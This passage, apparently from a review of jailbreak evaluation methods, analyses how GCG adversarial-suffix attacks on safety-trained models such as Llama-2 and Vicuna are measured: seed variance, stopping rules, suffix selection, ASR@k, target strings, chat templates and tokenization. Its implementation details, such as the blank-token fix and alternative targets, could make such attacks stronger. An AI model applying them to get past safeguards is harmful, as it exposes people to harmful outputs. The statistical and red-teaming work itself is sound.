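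φ also has a direct use here, because it turns the upper limit above into an estimate. The variance between reruns on the same requests is $(1-\phi)\,\bar p(1-\bar p)/N$. With 100 requests, that gives a standard deviation of 2.7 points for the genetic search on Vicuna, at a success rate of 74%, and 3.0 points on Llama-2. GCG may have a different φ, but it can't do worse than the limit unless requests broken in one run were somehow less likely to break in the next.

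*Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested GCG on the same requests as Zou and colleagues, the first 100 in AdvBench, so luck in the choice of requests can't explain any difference between their results. With GCG's default settings, Li and colleagues got 44% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, while Zou and colleagues got 56%. The 12-point difference is 1.7 standard deviations if φ is 0 and 2.0 if φ is 0.3, so luck in the search could produce it, but only barely. Li and colleagues also used a different judge, the model judge from HarmBench, which may explain part of the difference.

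### Search luck when one suffix serves every request

A universal rate doesn't average over separate searches, because all requests share one suffix. If the search finds a poor suffix, the attack does badly on every request. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis tested RollingGCG, a variant that lengthens the suffix one token at a time, and its universal suffix for Qwen3-8B worked on one request in 100. The loss had stayed unusually high, and they suspected that the optimisation had failed.

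Li and colleagues provide the best evidence of how large this effect is for GCG on Llama-2. They noticed that universal suffixes from repeated runs performed very differently, so they ran each attack ten times. Each run optimised a 20-token suffix on the first 10 AdvBench requests for 500 steps, then tested it on the other 510. The model always generated the most probable next token, and HarmBench's judge scored the replies. For plain GCG they reported the worst, average and best of the ten success rates.

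| Model | Worst | Average | Best | Rough standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.4% | 26.7% | 55.8% | 18 points |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.0% | 21.0% | 37.1% | 12 points |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 34.5% | 56.5% | 92.2% | 19 points |
| Phi-3-Mini-4K-Instruct | 20.4% | 35.8% | 46.3% | 8 points |

The last column gives an estimate of the standard deviation, which is the range divided by 3.08, the average ratio of range to standard deviation in samples of ten from a normal distribution. For Llama-2-7B, the worst, average and best values alone show that the standard deviation is between 13 and 29 points, so 18 is only a reasonable guess.

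With the same model, code and requests, one run of GCG worked on about two requests in 510 and another on more than half. However, these searches were much smaller than the original. On the Llama and Mistral models, Li and colleagues shortlisted 4 tokens per position and tested 20 candidates per step, while Zou and colleagues had used 256 and 512. In the individual setting, this reduction lowered the success rate on Llama-2-7B from 44% to 38%. A full-sized search might also vary less from run to run, but nobody seems to have published ten full-sized universal runs on this model.

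If a team makes $S$ universal suffixes and tests each on $N$ requests, the variance of the average rate is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{S} + \frac{p(1-p)}{N}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between suffixes. Testing more requests shrinks only the second part. With one suffix, 510 requests and the Llama-2-7B figures, the first part contributes 18 points of standard error and the second contributes 2. An individual experiment on just six unrelated requests would have about the same standard error. The effective sample size of a universal score is therefore close to the number of suffixes, however many requests the team tests.

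The interval of 70% to 96% around the 88% therefore describes how one particular suffix would do on more requests like those 25. It doesn't cover what GCG would achieve if someone ran the search again. The same is true of the interval of 76% to 90% for the 84 successes in 100 on unseen requests.

Chance could easily explain Paulus and colleagues' universal rates of 0.3% and 1.0%, since the worst of Li and colleagues' ten runs was about as low. Zou and colleagues' 84% is harder to attribute to chance because it is 28 points above the best of those ten runs, although they ran a larger search on more requests and used a different criterion for success. Because the 84% and the 1.0% each come from a single suffix, we can't tell how much of the 83-point gap between them is due to chance. The 4.2% in *What Counts as Attack Success?* has the same problem if a single suffix produced all the replies,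 but not if each request had its own.

Suffixes optimised on a single request vary just as much in how well they work on other requests. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, made 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma2-2B, each optimised on one AdvBench request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most worked on over 2% of the requests, and the strongest on between 20% and 60%. In a smaller experiment, they averaged the success rates of ten suffixes and repeated this for three seeds. The averages were 11.2 ± 2.1% on Gemma2, 2.1 ± 0.5% on Llama-3.1-8B and 35.1 ± 3.1% on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Averaging over ten suffixes evidently removes most of the chance variation.

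A small spread between seeds can also result from a very high success rate. The attack in *SALSA* (2026), which uses a trained generator to produce suffixes, succeeded 98.6 ± 1.1% of the time on Llama-2-13B-Chat over five seeds with 100 requests each. At that rate, chance in the individual searches can produce a spread of at most 1.2 points, so the result gives no reason to expect GCG to be equally steady at a 50% success rate. The five runs also used the same trained generator, so their spread doesn't include chance variation from training.

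### Luck in the replies

Most GCG experiments have the model pick the most probable token each time, which should give the same reply to the same prompt but doesn't always. When Alotaibi and Ahmed reran 700 prompts this way, 6.3% of the replies changed. Two tokens were almost tied, and the way the program grouped prompts into batches affected the arithmetic that decided between them. A changed reply can still get the same verdict. In its discussion of JailbreakBench, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls this randomness usually negligible for models that researchers run themselves, but estimates that it shifts the success rate by 1 to 3 percentage points for some models that they query remotely.

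Random sampling of replies adds more noise, but a team can average it out because generating a new reply takes far less compute than running a new search. *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024) reports GCG results on Llama-2-7B-Chat that average over 50 sampled replies to each prompt. Its score measures the overlap between the reply and the target text, so it isn't comparable with the rates above. Averaging 50 replies cuts the variance from sampling to a fiftieth but doesn't reduce the variance from the search. Beyer and colleagues recommend sampling several replies because people normally use chatbots with random sampling, and a suffix that works on the most probable reply may not work reliably when replies are sampled.

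In the individual setting, none of this widens the intervals above, because the chance $p_i$ already covers the reply as well as the search. In the universal setting, randomness in the reply belongs to the small second part of the variance.

### How many requests and seeds it takes to detect 10 points

Papers that propose a new attack often compare it with GCG on 50 or 100 requests. Suppose GCG's true rate is 50% and the new attack's is 60%. By the usual standard, an experiment should have an 80% chance of finding a difference that is significant at the 5% level. If each attack runs on its own random sample of requests, the number of requests per attack is

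$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.49}{0.01} \approx 385$$

A comparison with 100 requests per attack has only about a 30% chance of detecting the difference. It would reliably detect only differences of around 20 points or more.

Running both attacks on the same requests reduces the chance variation in the difference between their success rates, because hard requests lower both rates. The size of the reduction depends on φ between the two attacks, which is probably lower than φ between two runs of the same attack.

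| Design | Needed for each attack |
|---|---|
| Individual, different requests | 385 requests |
| Individual, same requests, φ = 0.3 | 270 requests |
| Individual, same requests, φ = 0.62 | 147 requests |
| Universal, standard deviation of 18 points | 51 suffixes |

Mazeika and colleagues reported 20 minutes per search, so 270 searches take 90 hours on one A100. A team could instead use those 90 hours to run three seeds on each of 90 requests. This would measure the difference on those 90 requests about as precisely but give weaker evidence about other requests.

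The analysis has to use the pairing too. Alotaibi and Ahmed did this for a defence that answers several altered copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote. The defence lowered the genetic search's success rate on Vicuna from 74% to 65%. In 300 paired attempts, 43 succeeded only without the defence and 15 only with it. McNemar's test uses just these 58 attempts, and its p-value of 0.0003 is the probability that a fair coin would split them at least this unevenly. The 300 attempts were three runs on the same 100 requests, so they weren't fully independent and the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value implies.

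For universal suffixes, the number required per attack is $2 \times 7.85 \times \sigma^2 / d^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $d$ is the difference to be detected, both in points. With a standard deviation of 18 points, detecting a 10-point difference takes 51 suffixes per attack. The standard deviation could be anywhere from 13 to 29 points, which would change that number to between 27 and about 130. Optimising a suffix on 25 requests can take up to 25 times as long as optimising one on a single request, so 51 of them could take over 400 hours. Few teams will do that for a baseline. Three suffixes per attack are enough to detect a difference of about 41 points, and ten are enough for about 23. Li and colleagues ran plain GCG and their own attack, GCG-LSGM-LILA, which changes how the search calculates its gradients, ten times each. The average success rates on Llama-2-7B were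 26.7% for plain GCG and 60.3% for their attack. That gap is more than four standard errors, so chance differences between suffixes are very unlikely to explain it.

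## Checking when the search stopped and which suffix was kept

Luck in the choice of requests and seeds leaves at least 32 of the 45 percentage points between the success rates of Guo and colleagues and Liu and colleagues unexplained. Some of that remainder may come from when each team stopped searching and which suffix it scored. A 500-step search passes through 500 suffixes and tests about 256,000 candidates, so two teams that made these choices differently could report very different rates from otherwise identical searches.

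### Rules for ending a search

Zou and colleagues ran a fixed 500 steps. Gray Swan AI's *nanoGCG*, a public implementation of GCG, runs 250 steps by default. Its documentation describes the default configuration as the original algorithm, so a paper that reports "GCG with default settings" may have run half as many steps as the original experiment.

The effect of running fewer steps depends on the model. In *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, Hu, Yu and colleagues ran GCG on all 520 AdvBench requests with a limit of 500 steps and an early exit. Searches averaged 20.6 minutes on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 3.0 minutes on Vicuna-7B. The two models have the same architecture and size, so a step should take about as long on either, which means the Vicuna searches averaged at most about 73 steps. Cutting the limit to 250 would hardly change the result on Vicuna.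 Nearly half the Llama-2 searches ran to the limit, so a lower limit could well remove some successes there.

Other rules end the search before it reaches its limit. The table shows whether each is likely to raise or lower the score, compared with running every step and scoring the last suffix.

| The search ends when | Example | Likely effect on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| it has run a fixed number of steps | Zou and colleagues (500); Gray Swan AI (250 by default) | a lower limit lowers it on models that are hard to attack |
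| the reply contains no refusal phrase | Guo and colleagues | raises the keyword rate; could move a model-judged rate either way |
| the target string is the model's most likely output | Dotsinski and Eustratiadis; optional in nanoGCG | probably small |
| the best candidate has not changed for a set number of steps ("patience") | Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (100 steps) | lowers it or leaves it unchanged |

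### Stopping on the keyword test

Measured by keyword matching, GCG's success rate was 100% on three of the four models that Guo and colleagues attacked. They attribute this to their use of keyword matching to decide when to stop the search. For one of those models, Mistral-7B, GPT-4 judged far fewer of the replies to be successes.

| Model | GCG, keywords | GCG, GPT-4 | COLD-Attack, keywords | COLD-Attack, GPT-4 |
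|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 100% | 92% | 100% | 86% |
| Guanaco-7B | 100% | 84% | 96% | 84% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 42% | 92% | 90% |

On Mistral, 29 of GCG's 50 replies passed the keyword test and failed GPT-4's.

Stopping on the scoring rule raises the score because the search gets many chances to pass and needs only one. Suppose that a reply which isn't a real success still passes the judge with probability $f$. If the team scores one suffix at the end, the chance of a false success is $f$. If the search stops at the first pass in $T$ checks, and the checks are independent, the chance is

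$$1 - (1 - f)^T$$

With $f$ = 0.5% and 500 checks, this probability is 92%. The real figure would be lower, because consecutive suffixes usually differ by one token and often get similar replies. Still, a judge that makes few mistakes on a random sample of replies can make many on replies that a search has selected for passing it. Guo and colleagues note that their list of refusal phrases lacks "I am unable", so a search could end on a refusal that starts with those words and be counted as a success.

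The same argument applies to any judge, including GPT-4. For their own method, COLD-Attack, Guo and colleagues generated eight candidates per request and had GPT-4 pick the reply that best fulfilled the request without refusing. They then used GPT-4, with a different prompt, to score that reply. The GCG suffixes, by contrast, were selected by keyword. On Mistral, each attack outscored the other under the judge that resembled its own selection test. GCG leads by 8 points on keywords and trails by 48 with GPT-4.

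The keyword rule can also raise or lower the rate of genuine successes. It keeps a working suffix that the published search, which follows only the loss, might have replaced. But it also ends the search at the first rambling or evasive reply, even though a later suffix might have produced a real answer.

The keyword stopping rule probably explains part of the gap between the Llama-2 results of Guo et al. and Liu et al. Such a rule should inflate the keyword rate most, and the gap is indeed larger by keywords (45 points) than by GPT judges (25 points). Measuring how much of the gap comes from the rule would require running the same code again with the rule switched off.

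### Stopping at the target string

Some implementations stop when the model, picking the most probable token each time, would produce the target string exactly. Gray Swan AI's implementation leaves this option off by default. Stopping early saves computation and should do little harm, because little loss is left to reduce once the model opens with the target. But the rule doesn't check whether an answer follows. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis found that Gemma-7B often began with something close to the target string and then refused. If the search stops at that point, it returns a suffix that meets the search objective but fails as an attack.

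Hu and colleagues report both how often their GCG searches stopped early and the success rate according to HarmBench's judge. Because there were 520 requests, readers can convert the percentages to counts.

| Model | Searches that stopped early | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 277 (53.3%) | 280 (53.8%) |
| Vicuna-7B | 511 (98.3%) | 517 (99.4%) |
| Zephyr-7B | 355 (68.3%) | 510 (98.1%) |

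They say only that GCG and their own attack used the same stopping criteria. A search likely stopped early when the model produced the target string exactly. In their experiments on AdvBench's harmful strings, where success means an exact match, they say that the early-stop rate and the success rate are the same. The searches evidently didn't stop based on the judge's verdict, because at least 155 searches on Zephyr succeeded without stopping early.

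If so, the Zephyr result shows that a model can comply without ever giving the target reply. On Llama-2 the two counts are almost equal, though they may not include the same requests. An early-stop rate is therefore no substitute for a success rate, since on Zephyr it would have been 30 percentage points too low.

### Stopping when progress stalls

Dotsinski and Eustratiadis also used a patience rule in their reimplementation. They limited each search to 500 steps but stopped it early if its best candidate had not changed for 100 steps.

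The patience rule can stop a search that would have improved. A long run of steps without progress may be bad luck in the random draws. If each step has a 2% chance of finding a new best suffix, the probability of 100 failures in a row is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. A search stopped this way at step 250 of 500 would have found five more improvements on average if it had continued. If the chance per step is 1%, the probability of 100 failures in a row is 37%. The published search can also accept a worse suffix and find a better one from there several steps later, but the steps in between count as steps without progress.

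Dotsinski and Eustratiadis wrote that early stopping "could be slightly degrading performance" to explain their low GCG rates. They did not measure the effect, so "slightly" is a guess. Their compute use suggests that the rule often took effect, at least in RollingGCG, which lengthens the suffix one token at a time. They had expected RollingGCG to use up to ten times as much compute as ordinary GCG, but it used about seven times as much, because early stopping usually ended the search at each length before its step limit. In RollingGCG, reaching the target string ends the whole attack, so patience must have ended the search whenever the attack moved on to the next length early. A rerun with patience switched off would show whether this matters for the individual rates. Until then, those rates are best read as results for GCG with this rule.

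### The last suffix, the best one, or any that worked

The name GCG is used for three slightly different procedures. The published algorithm returns the suffix it holds after the last step. Gray Swan AI's code returns the suffix with the lowest loss and also stores the suffix and loss from every step. *AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) describes ordinary GCG as continuing from the lowest-loss suffix found so far and returning it at the end. Keeping the lowest-loss suffix protects against a last step that raises the loss, so on average it should succeed at least as often as returning the last suffix, provided that lower loss goes with success.

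Liao and Sun tested how well the loss predicts success. They ran GCG on 30 AdvBench requests and kept every candidate suffix the search sampled. They compared the success rate of the lowest-loss suffix with the share of requests on which any saved suffix worked. An attack counted as successful only if the reply passed both a keyword test and a check by Beaver-Cost, a model that scores how harmful a reply is.

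| Model and setting | Lowest-loss suffix | Any saved suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, individual | 20% | 77% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, universal | 23% | 83% |
| Vicuna-7B, individual | 93% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B, universal | 93% | 100% |

The universal searches kept only the lowest-loss suffix from each step, to save memory and time. Both columns come from the same searches, so luck can't explain the increases. On Llama-2, the individual searches found a working suffix for each of 17 more requests but discarded it.

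Liao and Sun conclude that the loss is not a good reference for choosing a suffix. They trace many of the failures to the first token of the target. The loss is summed over all the target's tokens, so a suffix can have a low loss while the first token stays improbable. The model then opens with a refusal and continues refusing.

| | Suffix A | Suffix B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first target token | 0.2 | 0.6 |
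| Probability of each of the other 19, given those before it | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Loss | 1.80 | 2.51 |

Suffix A has the lower loss, so GCG selects it. But if "Sorry" has a probability of 0.7 as the first word after suffix A, the model will output "Sorry" and never reach the 19 tokens it would have predicted well. After suffix B, the model starts its response with the target.

A suffix with a high loss can also work, because the model may comply in different words from the target's. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (Kumar, Liao and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the earlier finding that a low loss is neither sufficient nor necessary for a successful attack.

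The loss is still useful. Liao and Sun observed that suffixes with a lower loss were more likely to work, and their counts suggest how much more. On Llama-2, the 23 requests with any success had about 12,300 working suffixes each. A search sampled between 192,000 and 256,000 candidates, so only 4% to 5% of all candidates worked, compared with 20% of the lowest-loss ones. This comparison somewhat overstates the value of the loss, since the candidates include those from the first steps, when almost nothing works. Even so, choosing a suffix by loss is clearly better than choosing at random, though clearly worse than testing the replies.

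The same holds in Dotsinski and Eustratiadis's results for two attacks that place the suffix at the start of the model's own reply. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack with a final loss of 1.45 worked on 3 of 100 requests, and the one with a loss of 0.55 worked on 71. On Gemma, both attacks reached a loss between 0.50 and 0.55, but both worked less than half as often as the better attack on Llama-3.1-8B. Loss can therefore help compare suffixes on one model, but it can't replace a success rate or show that one model is easier to attack than another.

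The "any saved suffix" rates of 77% and 83% are also more vulnerable to judge errors, because with some 200,000 candidates per request, even a rare error could turn a failure into a success. Kumar and colleagues found that Beaver-Cost often accepted replies that neither refused nor contained anything harmful. Such errors probably explain some of the 57-point increase, though nobody has rescored those candidates with a stricter judge.

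In Liao and Sun's second comparison, on 100 other AdvBench requests against Llama-2, GCG's individual rate was 1% for the lowest-loss suffix and 16% for any saved candidate. Neither figure estimates GCG's rate on AdvBench as a whole, because they deliberately included 56 requests on which individual searches had already failed even with every candidate saved. Their data collection gives a better estimate, with at least one working suffix for 318 of 445 requests (71%). In the universal setting, the lowest-loss suffix worked on 39 of the 100 requests, and at least one of 257 saved suffixes worked on 94.

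### Counting the best of several attempts

Counting an attack as successful if any saved suffix worked is a form of ASR@k in which each saved suffix is one attempt. An attempt in ASR@k can also be a new search or another reply to the same prompt.

If every attempt succeeds with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\mathrm{ASR@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

An attack that works 20% of the time would succeed at least once in ten attempts on 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% of requests.

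Real gains from extra attempts are usually smaller because requests differ in difficulty. Suppose an attack has a 40% chance on half of the requests and no chance on the others. Its rate for one attempt is still 20%, but ten attempts break nearly all of the first half and none of the second, for a rate of about 50%. The extra attempts are mostly spent on requests that the attack has already broken or cannot break. Similar attempts, such as suffixes from neighbouring steps of one search, add even less.

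Paulus and colleagues measured both rates for universal GCG on held-out requests and judged success by keywords. The last column shows the result of applying the formula to the one-attempt rate.

| Model | One attempt | Ten attempts | Ten equal, independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 36.7% | 82.7% | 99.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 29.4% | 81.2% | 96.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.2% | 99.0% | 99.8% |
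| Falcon-7B | 58.5% | 90.2% | over 99.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.0% | 2.1% | 9.6% |

The formula comes close to the measured rate only on Mistral. On Vicuna-7B, all ten suffixes failed on about 17% of requests, compared with the 1% expected if every request had the same chance of success. Converting a one-attempt rate into a ten-attempt rate therefore requires knowing how the chances vary between requests.

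The number of attempts can also change which attack looks best. With one attempt on Vicuna-7B, Paulus and colleagues' own attack, AdvPrompter, came last at 33.4%, behind GCG at 36.7% and Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN at 63.2%. With ten attempts it came first at 87.5%, ahead of AutoDAN at 84.9% and GCG at 82.7%. However, AdvPrompter writes a suffix in one or two seconds, whereas each extra GCG attempt was a new search that took 5.6 hours on average. Comparing the attacks at ten attempts each is fair if the attacker has unlimited time, but if computation is fixed, it greatly favours GCG, at least once AdvPrompter has been trained.

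Part of the gain from extra attempts may again come from errors in keyword matching. Paulus and colleagues rescored the Vicuna-7B replies with StrongREJECT, a GPT-4 judge that gives each reply a score between 0 and 1. GCG rose from 46.0% with one attempt to 69.0% with ten on this measure, a gain of 23 points, compared with 46 points by keyword matching.

Trained suffix generators rely on large values of *k*. Liao and Sun trained AmpleGCG on the working suffixes they had collected, and it reached 99% on their 100 test requests with 200 suffixes per request, while GCG reached 39% on the same requests with a single suffix. Kumar and colleagues retested AmpleGCG alongside their improved version and counted a success only when both HarmBench's judge and Beaver-Cost rated the response harmful.

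| Suffixes per request | AmpleGCG, Beaver-Cost alone | AmpleGCG, both judges | AmpleGCG-Plus, both judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93% | 81% | 90% |
| 200 | 99% | 90% | 95% |
| 400 | 99% | 93% | 97% |

With both judges, AmpleGCG gained 12 points just from trying 400 suffixes instead of 100. That is more than the 9-point gap between it and AmpleGCG-Plus at 100 suffixes.

Some papers keep one prompt per request and sample several replies to it. *Self-Instruct Few-Shot Jailbreaking* (Hua and Wei, 2025) samples 16 replies to each prompt at a temperature of 1.0 and defines two success rates. The response-level rate is the share of all replies that are harmful, and the sample-level rate, or ASR@16, is the share of requests with at least one harmful reply.

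The response-level and sample-level rates can differ widely. Hua and Wei drew 50 requests from AdvBench and collected 16 replies to each, or 800 replies per attack. If 80 of those replies are harmful, the response-level rate is 10%. The sample-level rate would also be 10% if all 80 came from five requests, but 100% if they were spread over all 50. If every reply independently had a 10% chance of being harmful, the expected sample-level rate would be 81%. The response-level rate is the right one to compare with a GCG rate based on one reply per request, although most GCG experiments take the most probable reply rather than a random one.

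## Checking the settings and the code

Two teams can follow the same stopping rule and still run different searches, because implementations of GCG differ. The published algorithm leaves several numbers for the user to set and does not specify how a program should handle text, chat templates or arithmetic. Researchers have measured how some of these choices affect the success rate, though mostly on HarmBench's requests or on newer models. The effects of other choices are only suspected.

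### The numbers a user can set

The table compares the original experiment, the defaults of nanoGCG and a 2026 reimplementation.

| Setting | Zou and colleagues | nanoGCG defaults (Gray Swan AI) | Dotsinski and Eustratiadis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step limit | 500 | 250 | 500 |
| Suffix length | 20 tokens | about 20 tokens | 10 tokens |
| Shortlist per position (*k*) | 256 | 256 | 2,048 |
| Candidates per step (*B*) | 512 | 512 | 512 |
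| Shortlisted swaps tested per step | at most 10% | at most 10% | at most 2.5% |
| Starting string | exclamation marks | a row of x's | exclamation marks, or x's for Llama |
| Universal search | adds requests one at a time | takes one request and one target per run | uses all 25 requests from the start |

Some papers ran more steps: Liu and colleagues used 1,000 and Hua and Wei used 1,024.

Knowing which program a paper used is not enough to know its settings. The documentation for nanoGCG includes a worked example with 500 steps, a shortlist of 64 and 64 candidates per step. Someone who copies the example tests at most 32,000 candidates per search, compared with 128,000 under the program's defaults and 256,000 in the original experiment. The program also has optional changes to the algorithm, all off by default. It can replace several tokens at once, keep a store of earlier suffixes, use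 a different loss or use a smaller model to screen the candidates first.

Only Li and colleagues have directly measured the effect of shortlist and batch size on Llama-2. The success rate was 6 points lower with their much smaller search. On 100 requests, that difference is less than one standard error, so the smaller search may have reduced the success rate slightly or not at all.

No one seems to have tested a shortlist of 2,048 against one of 256. The longer one may weaken the attack, because with 2,048 tokens per position, only about 64 of the 512 candidates come from the 256 most promising tokens, whereas in the original search they all do. But the gradient ranks tokens only roughly, so the lower-ranked ones may not be much worse. The effect of a 10-token suffix, which gives the search half as many tokens to adjust, is also unmeasured. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis used the same settings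 for all four of their universal attacks, which keeps their comparison fair but makes their GCG rates hard to compare with those from 2023.

Zou and colleagues gave no figures for how much adding requests one at a time helps a universal search. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis used all 25 requests from the start to save computation, whereas Zhu and colleagues say that adding requests gradually makes GCG faster. Each step takes longer when more requests are in use, so starting with all 25 saves time only if the search then needs far fewer steps.

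### The target string

Hua and Wei ran GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 50 requests. The ASR@16 was 42% with AdvBench's own targets. When they changed the target to the single word "Hypothetically", the ASR@16 fell to 20% and the share of all replies rated harmful fell from 16.1% to 6.5%.

The drop is from 21 requests to 10, and the 95% interval for the difference is 4 to 38 points. So the target very likely matters, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

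The drop is probably partly because "Hypothetically", unlike AdvBench's targets, does not restate the request. The single word is also a weak sign of agreement. In a separate test without GCG, Hua and Wei saw Llama-2 open with "Hypothetically" and then refuse.

A different target can also raise the success rate. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis accidentally ran RollingGCG with targets that left out "Sure" and began with a full stop. They expected worse results, but the attack did much better on Gemma-7B and Qwen3-8B and about the same on Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-8B it succeeded on 57% of requests, compared with 1% for the standard target. Most of that gap may be luck, since each rate depends on a single suffix and the 1% came from the search that they suspected had failed.

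They noticed that none of the three models naturally began a reply with "Sure", even when the request was harmless. Beyer and colleagues measured this mismatch on more models by giving each one a harmless request for a blog post and calculating the loss for a reply beginning "Sure, here's". The loss varied widely between models and was extremely high for several that had received extra safety training. GCG may therefore score badly on a model partly because the model rarely begins replies that way, and a target closer to its usual style might work better.

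Small differences in punctuation may matter too. The example targets in nanoGCG's documentation end with a colon and two line breaks, which AdvBench's targets lack. The effect on GCG is unknown, but Dotsinski and Eustratiadis found that adding a colon and one line break raised the success rate of a different attack, which writes the target directly into the model's reply, from 61% to 98% on Qwen.

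### Chat templates, system prompts and model versions

GCG optimises the suffix for one exact token sequence, which includes the chat template and any system prompt. Changing either changes the loss, the gradients and the search path.

Hua and Wei attacked Llama-2 without a system prompt, as Zhu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues had done, whereas Zou and colleagues used the older default system prompt. No paper has isolated how this difference affects GCG's success rate on AdvBench.

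Beyer and colleagues isolated such effects on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by running GCG for 250 steps on the first 100 HarmBench requests and changing one or two details at a time. A request counted as broken if the suffix from any step worked. The "strict" filter in the table is their own check for suffixes that a user could not type.

| Template | Filter on candidates | Number format | ASR |
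|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's recommended template | strict | 16-bit | 77% |
| Hugging Face library's default | strict | 16-bit | 85% |
| Meta's | nanoGCG's | 16-bit | 78% |
| Meta's | non-ASCII characters allowed | 16-bit | 73% |
| Meta's | strict | 8-bit | 71% |
| no system message | strict | 16-bit | 47% |

With 100 requests per run, the difference between two success rates near 77% has a standard error of about 6 points, or slightly less because the runs used the same requests. Only the 30-point drop without a system message is clearly larger than chance variation. The other changes may have real effects, but this experiment was too small to establish them.

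Removing Llama-2's old system prompt should make that model easier to attack, but removing the system message from Llama-3.1 made GCG much less successful. Removing a system prompt therefore doesn't always make a model easier to attack, and a correction worked out for one model can't be applied to another.

Templates can also change without the researcher noticing. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which introduces a toolbox for testing attacks on language models, found that some templates supplied with models on Hugging Face differ from the developers' own, and others have the wrong token at the end of a turn. Some templates insert the current date, so the same code sends a different prompt the next day. The toolbox saves the full token sequence from every step, so another team can check exactly what the model received.

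The same short model name can also refer to different versions. According to Zhu and colleagues, the original GCG experiment used Vicuna 1.3, which is based on the first Llama, while they used Vicuna 1.5, which is based on Llama 2. GCG's universal rates were similar in the two experiments. The original got 100% on training requests and 98% on held-out ones, and Zhu and colleagues got 97.1% and 96.4%. But when rates are this close to 100%, even a sizable change in the model's resistance might not show.

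### The blank token at the start of a reply

A single missing token has the largest effect anyone has measured on Llama-2. The model begins every reply with a token that stands for a space and is invisible in the printed reply. Beyer and colleagues point out that the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, does not add this token to the target automatically, even with the correct template, so the researcher has to insert it.

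If the target omits the blank token, the search tries to make "Sure" the first token, where the model would normally put the blank. If the blank has a probability of 0.99, "Sure" can have a probability of at most 0.01, which adds at least 4.6 to the loss. The search then has to find a suffix that makes the model skip the blank. If the target includes the blank, the first token adds only 0.01 to the loss, and the search can work on the words.

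Beyer and colleagues ran the correct and misaligned versions of GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using the first 100 HarmBench requests, Meta's template and no system prompt. After 250 steps, the correct version had succeeded on 91% of requests and the misaligned version on 63%. The correct version also reached less than half the loss of the misaligned one. The 28-point gap in success rate is about five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

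Both rates again count success at any step, so the gap for a single final suffix could be larger or smaller than 28 points.

An error like this could explain much of the difference between the individual Llama-2 rates quoted from different papers. It would also fit the teams' close agreement on Vicuna, where a search with the error might still succeed. But there is no direct evidence that any of those teams made it. Beyer and colleagues note that papers often leave such details out, and that finding the error means comparing the model's reply with the target token by token. Gray Swan AI's program has an option to add a space before the target, but it is off by default, so users must know which models need it.

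### Suffixes that change when the model reads them back

GCG works with tokens, but a user can only send text. The conversion can change the suffix:

1. The search finds a sequence of tokens with a low loss.
2. The program turns the tokens into text.
3. The chat software splits that text into tokens again, following the tokenizer's own rules.
4. If the new split differs from the original, the model receives a sequence that the search never tested.

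For example, suppose a vocabulary contains the tokens "un", "lock" and "unlock". The search may produce "un" followed by "lock". When this is converted to text and tokenized again, it becomes the single token "unlock". The model's input then contains a suffix that is one token shorter and has a different loss.

The reported success rate can depend on whether the scoring program gives the model the suffix's original tokens or its text. Using the original tokens can make the rate too high, because an attack may count as a success even though no text a user could type would produce those tokens. If the program sends the text instead, the model may receive different tokens from the ones the search optimised, so the attack may fail and the reported rate may be too low.

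To deal with this, most implementations turn each candidate into text and back, and discard it if the tokens have changed. nanoGCG applies this filter by default. But *AdversariaLLM* reports that earlier programs check the suffix on its own, which misses changes at its edges, where the last letters of the request can merge with the first letters of the suffix, or the end of the suffix with the template's next marker. *AdversariaLLM* therefore tokenizes the whole conversation at once and checks all of it. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis also check each candidate together with the rest of the prompt. Zhu and colleagues avoid part of the problem in their own attack by storing the suffix as text and tokenizing it again each time it grows.

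Filters discard a large share of candidates. In data from 3,000 GCG runs, nanoGCG's filter removed 54.7% of sequences and the stricter one removed 56.4%. If the same shares apply at each step, 512 candidates leave about 220 to 230 to test, unless the program draws replacements. Two programs with the same *B* may therefore test quite different numbers of candidates.

The stricter filter caught about 4% of the sequences that nanoGCG's filter let through, and up to 15% in some cases. The problem affected 94% of runs, but it seems to have had little effect on the success rate, at least on Llama-3.1, where the two filters gave 77% and 78%.

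*AdversariaLLM* also reports that its corrections, which include the blank token and end-of-turn tokens as well as the filter, together raised GCG's success rate by up to 28%. Its example is Llama-2 on HarmBench requests. Beyer and colleagues measured a 28-point gap for the blank token alone, which suggests that the blank token accounts for most of the improvement. The two papers share a corresponding author, Tim Beyer, so they may not be independent evidence.

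The starting string matters for the same reason. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis began with x's on Llama-3.1 because the token for an exclamation mark changed when they converted it to text and back. Each new candidate keeps all but one of the current tokens, so if the starting string fails the check, nearly all of the first candidates will too. Zou and colleagues used exclamation marks on Llama-2, which has a different tokenizer, so their experiment may not have had this problem.

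### Differences between implementations

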